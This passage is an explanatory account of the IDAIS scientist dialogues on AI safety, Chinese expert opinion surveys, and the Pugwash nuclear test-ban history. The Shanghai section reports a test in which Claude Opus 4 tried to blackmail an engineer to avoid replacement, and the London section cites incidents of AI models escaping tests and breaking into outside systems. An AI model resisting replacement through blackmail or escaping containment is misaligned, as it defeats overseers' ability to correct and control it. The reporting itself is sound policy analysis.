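Gardels printed a different version, in which the funds would eventually reach a third of AI research and development. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, so he may have worked from a draft. If he did, participants removed the figure late in the process, but the two versions do not show who objected to it or why.

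The online magazine Futurism criticised the Venice statement for being vague about what the risks are and how they might arise. The criticism is fair if the Venice statement is read on its own, because it relies on the Beijing statement to define the dangers.

The lists of signatories also differ. The IDAIS list has 31 names, including 11 people who worked in China, and Yao is the only Chinese academician on it. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also names Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, as signatories. Zhang was one of the convenors, so his absence from the IDAIS list is probably a clerical error.

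Several signatories were not scientists, including Mary Robinson, the former Irish president; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs a European committee on AI standards. Tsinghua AIR names all three among the people who joined the scientists for the second day's discussion, so they may have had little part in writing the text.

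After the meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a source for policies and regulations. He was well placed to know, but he did not name a specific policy, and as a founder of the dialogues he had an interest in their success.

### Shanghai, July 2025

IDAIS met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The meeting focused on deception by AI systems.

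The signatories declared that some existing systems had shown both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, meaning that the systems could do this and tended to when the occasion arose. Two months earlier, for example, the American developer Anthropic had reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 learned that a newer model would replace it and often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. Researchers had invented the scenario, so the result shows what the model could do under pressure but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

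Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, says that earlier IDAIS texts had placed the risks largely in the future. That is true of loss of control, but the signatories at Ditchley Park had already described misuse as a near-term danger and pointed out that people could easily bypass developers' safety filters.

The participants in Shanghai demanded that developers test advanced models rigorously before release and monitor them before and after release. They also demanded that the international community agree on red lines that countries can verify, with a body to coordinate standards. Their third demand was that researchers develop systems that are "safe by design", which means building in safety from the start instead of adding it to a finished model.

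IDAIS lists 32 signatories, and 15 of them worked for organisations in China, more than at any earlier meeting. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were again the academicians. Two other signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. It advises on policy and helps set standards. Despite its name, it is not a national academy with elected members, but its staff are closer to the daily work of government than a university professor with an academy title.

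Bowen Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not on the list, although two of his researchers are. His absence from the list does not mean he opposed the text. According to Concordia AI, he had suggested red lines for AI a year earlier, and his laboratory published a framework that month with red lines for self-replication, deception and other dangers. The laboratory also tested 18 models for signs of crossing these lines.

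As in Beijing, the group presented its statement to officials and company executives, and Hinton also had separate meetings. The technology news site TMTPost reported that on 24 July he and other conference guests met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Yao also attended. Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, as he did in his public speeches that week. This is plausible, but the official summaries do not confirm it, because they mention safety without identifying particular dangers.

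### London, April 2026

The London meeting, from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. Participants warned that within a year, "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They expected some damage whatever governments did, but thought urgent action could still prevent harm to society as a whole. Tsinghua University published the statement in both languages.

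The year ends in April 2027, so this is the only IDAIS warning with a short deadline. It will still be hard to judge, because the signatories did not define a state-level capability. Another attack that disabled hospital computers would not by itself prove the forecast right, because criminals were doing this long before AI could help them. Better evidence would be an attack in which AI let people with few skills or resources do something that previously required a government's experts.

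In August 2026, more than 100 technology and cybersecurity companies made a similar forecast, warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing, Tech Giants Warn*. These companies understand the technology, but some also sell protection against such attacks. That autumn, Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) described incidents in which AI models had escaped poorly secured tests and broken into outside systems. The incidents support the signatories' view of what models can do, but do not show that poorly resourced attackers can use such models.

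The London statement makes more practical demands than the earlier statements. It calls for governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, delay a model's release. These rules should be in a legal agreement, not left to voluntary promises. The statement also calls for trusted defenders to get a model first, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. It says that governments should share information about attacks across borders, and that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

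On biology, the signatories wanted governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They proposed graded oversight of AI models, similar to the safety levels laboratories use for handling pathogens. They also wanted developers of downloadable (open-weight) models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a text in which they agreed that delaying release is especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. This is some evidence against the objection that they are mouthpieces for the Chinese state. Openness suits China's AI industry, so scientists concerned only with helping that industry would have had reason to leave the point out.

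Tsinghua University labels the English text the original and the Chinese text an official translation, but the two differ in places. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These discrepancies are probably translation errors, but the texts also define a non-state actor differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private contractor who hacks on a government's orders might fit the English definition but not the Chinese one.

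Tsinghua University names Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, so the two academicians who signed at Ditchley Park signed again in London. Neither of the university's accounts mentions a meeting with officials.

### How the demands changed

| Subject | Ditchley Park, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Governments should define them | Five lines | Beijing's lines, with early-warning thresholds | Global lines that countries can verify | None; thresholds for cyberattack capability |
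| Proof of safety | Developers satisfy regulators during training and before release | Developers bear the burden of proof | Quantitative safety case and independent audit | Testing before release, monitoring before and after | Testing before release above a cyber threshold |
| Registration | Models above a capability threshold | Models and training runs above a threshold | Part of a minimum standard for all countries | Not in IDAIS's summary | None |
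| Safety spending | One third of AI research budgets | One third of AI research budgets | "A significant fraction" of global AI research spending | Safe-by-design research; no figure in IDAIS's summary | Public funding, no figure |
| International arrangements | A coordination process | Institutions with enforcement powers; market access tied to an audit | A body of national safety authorities; market access as a possible incentive | A body for standards and verification | Sharing of threat information; coordination led by the US and China |
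| Dangerous systems | Immediate shutdown of all copies | International controls on development and deployment | Contingency plans and automatic shutdown | Not in IDAIS's summary | Delayed release and restricted access |

The red lines became more specific in Beijing, and in Venice the participants added a procedure for enforcing them. Proposals on misuse became much more detailed in London. Meanwhile, the spending target, general registration and the threat to exclude countries from world markets disappeared. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, appears in the London text only as a later danger for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

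A demand missing from one statement has not necessarily been abandoned, because each meeting had its own subject and participants in London described their measures on cyberattacks as illustrative. Still, the change of subject probably made agreement easier. Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, and either can support action against them without admitting that its own country's AI might escape control.

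### Other joint statements

Some of the same scientists have signed statements outside IDAIS. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It contained no policy proposals, so people who disagreed about regulation could all support it.

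*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, is much closer to the IDAIS statements. Its 25 authors include Xue and two Chinese academicians, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Six of the authors had signed at Ditchley Park. The early version, from the same month as that meeting, also called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, so the two texts are not independent support for the one-third figure. But the paper is better evidence of its authors' views than a signature on a statement, because *Science* requires every author to approve the final manuscript.

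*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out a research agenda rather than a set of rules. Its topics include how to assess the risk of loss of control and how to build trustworthy systems. Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue helped plan the conference behind it. Governments and companies can accept a list of research questions more easily than the red lines, which would limit what they may build.

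The superintelligence statement of October 2025 went further than any IDAIS text. In it, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported developing it. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed the statement.

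In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks. Developers would initially isolate these models from outside networks, and the body would keep a register of serious incidents. Reuters names Hinton and Bengio as signatories but no Chinese scientist, so its report leaves unclear whether any academician signed. It reports that Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk.

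### What a signature can prove

A signature proves that someone was willing to support a text publicly on a certain date. Signing carries some risk for a Chinese academician. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have signed repeatedly since 2023 and both remain at Tsinghua, so they evidently judged the risk acceptable and the government has tolerated their involvement.

A signature does not show who wrote a passage, how confident the signatory was in it, or which demands mattered most to them. People often sign a statement because they support its general direction. Zeng signed the Beijing statement but later presented slides on "rethinking" the red lines. Zeng's *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* sets red lines for people as well as for AI, including one against giving up meaningful human control. This is compatible with the Beijing statement, which its signatories meant to extend, but his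 signature alone would not have revealed that he wanted more.

The number of signatures can mislead as well. IDAIS's list for Venice includes five people from the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, and the president of the Berggruen Institute. These organisers may sincerely support the statement, but their signatures add little evidence that it persuaded anyone else. Many people also signed more than one statement. If Ya-Qin Zhang signed in Venice, seven people signed all of the first four: the four convenors, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

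The way organisers choose participants also makes agreement likely. Suppose a country has 1,000 senior AI researchers, of whom 100 worry about loss of control. Organisers who want a productive meeting invite 15 of those 100, and all 15 sign a warning. The organisers could produce the same list if 900 of the 1,000 were worried, so the signatories' unanimity doesn't show how common the concern is. Drafting can strengthen the effect, because participants can remove a sentence that someone refuses to sign, and people who still disagree can leave their names off.

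Even with this selection, the statements show that scientists from both countries can support the same specific proposals. Agreeing on detailed red lines took work even among people who shared a general concern. But another group of scientists might have chosen different dangers. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* describes an initiative that Chinese science organisations issued in April 2026, the month of the London meeting. The initiative also called for AI to remain under human control, but the risks that China Daily picked out from it were algorithm abuse, false information, privacy leaks and the manipulation of models.

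## How far the signatories speak for Chinese experts: surveys and studies of documents

The Chinese scientists who sign IDAIS statements are probably more worried about an AI catastrophe than most of their colleagues at home. This is uncertain because nobody appears to have published a representative survey of AI researchers in China on catastrophic risk. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from the same small group.

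### Surveys of AI researchers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive, and they analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% of respondents named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control problems. More named malicious use (11%) or misinformation (9%).

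About 8% of respondents who gave a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China. If they answered as the whole sample did, about nine of them put existential risk first, too few for a reliable comparison with other countries. The survey was also available only in English, so it probably missed Chinese researchers who follow Western debates less closely.

The question measured priorities rather than beliefs, so a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe might still name misinformation because it does harm every day. The 3% figure therefore does not mean the other 97% would refuse to sign a statement like those from IDAIS.

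Opinion may also have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But the two surveys used different questions, and an overall figure cannot show what researchers in China think.

In a 2023 survey, the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation that Zeng runs, asked students and scholars in AI-related fields whether "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level, was possible. About 76% thought it was, though most did not expect it before 2050.

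### Students at two elite universities

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent up to $2.80. They compared the answers with polls of American adults, mostly from 2022 and 2023.

| View | Chinese students | American adults |
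|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
| AI could threaten humanity's survival | 17% | 44% |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55–82% |

The polls worded their questions differently, so small differences between their results mean little, but the gap on human survival is large. The students also ranked AI as a less likely cause of human extinction than nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Yet when they ranked the dangers of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance or loss of privacy. These answers are compatible, because someone can think extinction is unlikely and still care about it more than about biased algorithms.

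About 61% of the students rejected the idea that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Only 17% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, so at least 43% of the sample held the first view but not the second. IDAIS's call for cooperation may therefore have much wider support among educated Chinese people than its warnings do.

The respondents were students, not AI researchers, and may not have answered freely. They were anonymous but had to submit their IDs on WeChat, China's main messaging app, to be paid. Corvino and Li point out that the answers on regulation and cooperation match the government's preferences. Caution is a less convincing explanation for the answers about extinction, a less political subject.

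### Two studies of documents

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading figures in both countries. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and scholars likely to advise them. They found that experts in both countries worried about AI systems that improve themselves or escape human control. They called the Chinese scholars who feared an existential threat an "influential minority".

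That phrase is a judgement rather than a measurement. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Their method can show that some prominent Chinese experts are worried, but it would have missed those who are not.

The study also relies partly on people who sign IDAIS statements. Of the seven Chinese quotations about safety it gives as examples, three come from a single technical standard, two from Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng, and one from the 2021 paper that Gao co-wrote. The seventh is from Bingxing Fang, a cybersecurity specialist, who warned in 2020 that AI systems willing to harm people to protect themselves would bring disaster.

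The same names recur in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Apart from officials and institutions, the memo quotes four people: Yao, Zeng, Xue and Qian Xiao, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua. MIRI wanted to show that China was willing to cooperate, so it had good reason to quote more scientists if it knew of them.

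Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) chose their material more systematically for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They gathered 44 government and company documents in April 2024 and read them line by line in the original languages, recording each risk and policy mentioned. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what institutions in each country told domestic audiences. They then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

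The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. It was strong on transparency, meaning how much users can learn about an AI system and its outputs. Transparency is a more ordinary concern than loss of control, and a government can support it without expecting a catastrophe.

Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so he has an interest in finding common ground. The study's method limits how far that could affect the result, because two researchers graded each case of overlap independently and then settled their disagreements. But they did not calculate how consistently different people coded the same passages. Many of the American passages came from an executive order by Biden that Donald Trump has since rescinded.

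Similar wording can also reflect different concerns. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Policies and company papers are better evidence of what governments could discuss than of what most scientists believe. A few specialists can put a clause about self-replicating AI into a standard even if their colleagues think the danger is remote.

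### Other senior scientists

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay that draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, describes the views of Tiejun Huang, Bowen Zhou and Bo Zhang. Logogram chose them partly because they are among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety, so they may be more worried than most. Huang and Zhou also have ties to IDAIS. Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting, and Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting.

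Huang has supported both a pause in AI development and faster work on defences. In 2015 he argued that machines could surpass the human brain. He hoped they would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted they might turn out to be "angels or devils". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In 2024 he predicted that AI would be able to do anything people can within 20 years. In a mid-2025 interview he said the right approach was to speed up work on defences, not to slow development, and compared this to building a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear. But he gave no sign of having withdrawn his support for the pause.

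Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject more recently. In 2024 he proposed that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He called this the "AI-45° Law", after the 45° line that equal progress would make on a graph. He has since argued for building safety into AI systems during development.

Bo Zhang, an academician who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, put more emphasis on existing systems. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had "already lost control" of rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks are hard to direct and explain. At the time he considered deepfake fraud a serious danger and dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than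 themselves. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise such problems.

All three take loss of control seriously, as the IDAIS signatories do. They differ over when it might happen and how to respond, and Gao's view of AGI as a distant possibility widens the range of views further.

Some of these differences may come from how Chinese scientists imagine advanced AI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Scientists who expect slow progress would expect more time to notice and correct mistakes.

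That difference may be narrowing. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, November 2026), reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". But executives who want to build such systems do not necessarily fear them.

### The New York Times and Wired in 2026

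Two American publications gave apparently conflicting accounts of Chinese opinion within four months. In March 2026, *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* in The New York Times described China as largely optimistic about AI. It cited a KPMG survey in which 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. It suggested that Chinese people found AI useful in daily life, heard their government promote it, and associated new technology with rising living standards.

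In June, Wired published *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. The reporter had attended an AI conference in Beijing with sessions on models that could improve their own code. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), experts told Wired that competition without cooperation carried cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both the US and China. Some of the alarm came from outside China, including a widely quoted remark by an MIT scientist that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment."

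The choice of interviewees explains most of the difference. The New York Times quoted a film director, a games developer, a technology writer and a professor who studies the digital economy, but no AI safety researcher. Its coverage focused mainly on public attitudes and issues such as jobs and deepfakes. Wired interviewed AI specialists, some of whom would have been worried in March too. Yao and Zeng had been giving warnings for years.

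Experts' concern about cyberattacks may nevertheless have grown that spring. The IDAIS meeting in London warned about such attacks in April, between the two articles. China's leaders also spoke more openly about loss of control later in the year. But there is little sign that Chinese developers as a group became alarmed. In September, Lin (2026) reported in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that developers dismissed American warnings as hypocrisy and that people in China saw loss of control as an American problem.

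The same month, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) described a small Chinese community concerned with the risks of the most advanced AI. This community appeared to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Lee wrote that Chinese developers usually worry less about a future catastrophe than about breaking rules on political content, which could endanger their business. Researchers would have to interview the same people more than once to establish whether expert opinion changed in 2026.

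### Public statements and private views

Chinese scientists may be more worried than they admit in public. The government promotes AI as a source of economic growth, and The New York Times reported that censors had removed posts about crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Lawfare lists other censored material, including articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, academics as well as officials "used careful language on stage", according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

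Censorship affects some subjects more than others. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. It reports that Chinese summaries conveyed the warnings credibly and with urgency, but often avoided the subjects of competition with the United States and Communist Party control. Chinese experts can also criticise wasteful investment in AI, as Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* shows. It is therefore probably safer for a scientist to warn about superintelligence than to accuse the government of racing towards it.

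Public statements can also exaggerate concern. Logogram suspects that some experts, especially those who took up AI safety recently and have said little of substance about it, discuss it to join a global class of far-sighted thinkers. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post, argues that Chinese scientists know which words Western colleagues want to hear. But the post offers little evidence about particular scientists, and many of the speeches Logogram cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

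Bo Zhang's 2022 speech and Yao's early warnings came before Xi publicly called for human control, which suggests that the two scientists spoke more from conviction than conformity. A scientist who repeats the point now takes less risk, so the statement is weaker evidence of private views. Warnings that conflict with the speaker's interests are stronger evidence. For example, Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively’* reports that a senior DeepSeek representative admitted he worried about AI's effect on society.

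Organisations' actions are also evidence, although some are not public. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks without publishing the results, so it may be more concerned than its public record suggests. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but Logogram notes that his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou's laboratory has produced much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

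## The Pugwash conferences and the treaties on nuclear tests and missile defence

Historians can read much of what Soviet officials wrote about the early Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, whereas outsiders cannot read what Chinese officials have written about IDAIS. These records show who chose the participants, what instructions they were given and what they told the Communist Party afterwards. It is harder to establish whether the conferences changed government policy, though participants and some historians credit them with a part in the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

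### How Pugwash began

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London signed by eleven people, including Albert Einstein. They warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the whole human race and called on scientists to meet. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how an organisation grew out of this meeting. A small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on a colleague's personal recommendation. American, Soviet and British scientists dominated it for the first five years. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it. The organisers also preferred to settle sensitive matters in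 person or by telephone, so they left few written records for historians.

Chinese scientists took part in the Pugwash conferences at first. Zhou Peiyuan, an eminent physicist, attended the first conference and three of the next five. But the Chinese government withdrew them in 1960 and did not let them return until 1985.

### Soviet delegates and their instructions

The Communist Party's leadership approved the Soviet delegation to the first conference. Fabian Lüscher reconstructs the arrangements from the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in a chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). Three of the four delegates were scientists from the academy. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and aide but also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service. The delegation's leader, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, was a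 vice-president of the academy and a former deputy minister who had belonged to the party since 1932.

Delegates to the second conference, in Canada in 1958, carried twelve pages of written instructions. These told them to campaign for an end to nuclear tests and to bring up Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched a few months earlier, as a reminder of what Soviet rockets could do. Delegates to the next conference, in Austria, also had written instructions, and were supposed to get the participants to condemn American and British intervention in the Middle East.

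The party also used Pugwash for publicity. In the summer of 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out that a growing number of scientists abroad shared Moscow's support for a test ban. The party then ordered a petition, which 198 Soviet scientists had signed by mid-August, and a conference in Moscow that drew more than 2,000 people.

After the first Pugwash conference, Topchiev reported fierce political arguments to the academy's governing body but concluded that scientists with different convictions could find a "common language" on matters vital to humanity. His account of the arguments showed that he had defended the party's position, and the possibility of a common language gave the party a reason to send him again.

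Historians have to read reports of the Pugwash conferences with care. The public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere". But the Soviet delegates reported internally that the Americans had made accusations from the start, and they complained especially about Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist.

Topchiev brought foreign ideas to the Soviet leadership. In 1958 the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested private talks among ten to fifteen Soviet and American scientists. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet atomic programme took the proposal to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the party approved it that June. The talks began after the 1960 conference and grew into the group that later discussed missile defence.

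In October 1959 Topchiev also sent the party's Central Committee a paper in which Szilard defended a "balance of terror", where each side's ability to destroy the other's cities would deter attack. This contradicted the official Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev called the proposal cynical and advised against publishing it.

The scientists' access to political leaders did not guarantee influence over policy. On 30 September 1958, ten days after the Austrian conference ended, Khrushchev abandoned the halt to nuclear tests he had announced in March.

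### Western governments' suspicions

American scientists attended without written orders, but some politicians doubted their loyalty. Eaton added to their doubts by praising the Soviet Union and accepting its Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Paul Rubinson, in the same volume as Lüscher, writes that when the main American organiser visited President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, in March 1960, Kistiakowsky said he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report that portrayed the American participants as dupes.

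According to Kraft and Sachse, the attitude of Western governments to Pugwash changed with the Moscow conference of 1960. Officials in Washington and London began to see the conferences as a way to communicate with the Soviet Union and sent scientific and policy advisers to them, which moved Pugwash from Track II towards Track 1.5. Participants in these years included Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, and the British nuclear physicist John Cockcroft.

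Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became Pugwash's most important link to the White House. After attending the Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with President-elect John F. Kennedy on a test ban. Kennedy then made Wiesner his science adviser.

The Soviet Union nevertheless resumed nuclear tests in 1961, and conservative senators later accused Soviet scientists of having lied to Wiesner in Moscow. The scientists may have been sincere, because they did not control the tests and may not have known their government's plans, but their statements had still been a poor guide to its intentions.

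Pugwash lost favour in Washington under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson. In 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to have Johnson send the conference the kind of official greeting Kennedy had sent. American scientists, too, adjusted what they said to keep their access. Bernard Feld, a leading member of the American group, admitted taking a more "establishment" attitude than usual at the 1965 conference because many people in Washington regarded it as a test.

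### The sealed seismic stations and the 1963 treaty

Talks on a nuclear test ban repeatedly stalled over verification. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. An atmospheric explosion is fairly easy to detect from abroad because its radioactive debris drifts across borders. An underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock and shakes the ground like a small earthquake, so distant instruments may record the tremor without showing what caused it.

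The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government feared espionage. In August 1960 the Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In a joint statement of April 1962, which appears in HistoryCentral's *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Letters*, the United States and Britain called inspection inside the Soviet Union a point of "cardinal importance".

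In September 1962, at the Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of automatic recording stations, which newspapers soon called "black boxes". According to a bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, sealed instruments would record tremors without any staff. The host country would periodically hand the boxes to an international authority, which would check them and analyse the records. The authority would get measurements from inside the country without stationing foreigners there.

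Such stations could make a small number of inspections more effective. If distant instruments leave 30 unexplained tremors a year in one country, and one of them is a secret test, inspectors who choose three sites at random have a one in ten chance of visiting the right one. If sealed stations nearby identify 20 of the other tremors as earthquakes, ten remain, and the chance rises to three in ten. But the stations could not replace inspectors altogether, because a record of shaking may leave doubt about the cause, whereas radioactive traces at the site would prove that a nuclear explosion had taken place.

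The idea reached heads of government within months. In November 1962 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said the West was "only too anxious" to use the boxes if they could help bring about a treaty, according to a press report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. On 19 December, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. He added that the stations were not a Soviet idea and had come from scientists at the Pugwash meeting in London.

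Kennedy welcomed the return to inspections but not the number proposed. In the talks that followed in January, the United States proposed eight to ten inspections, according to a later bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans regarded the black boxes as a supplement to inspections and to each country's own instruments. They came down to seven inspections and the Soviets stayed at three, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that spring.

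In July 1963, negotiators set aside the problem of detecting underground tests by leaving those tests out of the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each government could detect violations with its own equipment, so it needed neither inspectors nor sealed stations. It allows underground tests as long as the debris stays within the country's borders. Detecting those tests was left to later negotiators, and to scientists who took up the problem again in the 1980s.

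The scientists made their proposal three months before Khrushchev's offer, which supports the claim that Pugwash influenced him. But American negotiators had already suggested that unmanned stations might supplement international control posts and inspectors. The scientists contributed a version that experts from both countries supported, which made it easier for either government to adopt.

In the letter, Khrushchev also said where the idea he adopted had come from, which is evidence usually missing in such cases. He had a reason to mention Pugwash, since Kennedy would find it harder to reject a proposal that Western scientists had helped to make. Even so, he could not have cited the London discussion unless someone had told him about it.

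Pugwash explains the form of Khrushchev's offer better than it explains his decision to make one. After the missile crisis, both leaders wanted an agreement to reduce tension. Automatic stations also suited the Soviet government, which wanted as few foreign inspectors as possible. The scientists influenced the Soviet negotiating position, but their proposal did not become part of a binding commitment.

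The Pugwash conferences may have helped the test-ban treaty in other ways. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". His opinion carries weight because he worked on the subject in the White House, although he was also judging his own work. There were other unofficial contacts, including the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Public fear of radioactive fallout also put pressure on both governments, and a ban on atmospheric tests addressed that fear directly.

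### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The second case concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. American scientists argued that ABMs would be ineffective against a determined opponent and would speed up the arms race, while many people assumed they could only make a country safer.

Their reasoning depends on how a rival would respond. Suppose country A believes it can deter country B only if 100 of its warheads would reach their targets. B then builds a defence that might stop anywhere from 20 to 100 warheads. A plans for the worst and increases its force from 100 to 200. If the defence turns out to stop only 20, then 180 get through, which is 80 more than B would have faced with no defence.

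Missile defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A weak defence works best against an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles, so one side might fear that the other planned to strike first and then use its defence against the few missiles that survived. This argument assumes that each side's safety depends on the other's ability to retaliate, which was the balance of terror that Topchiev had called cynical in 1959.

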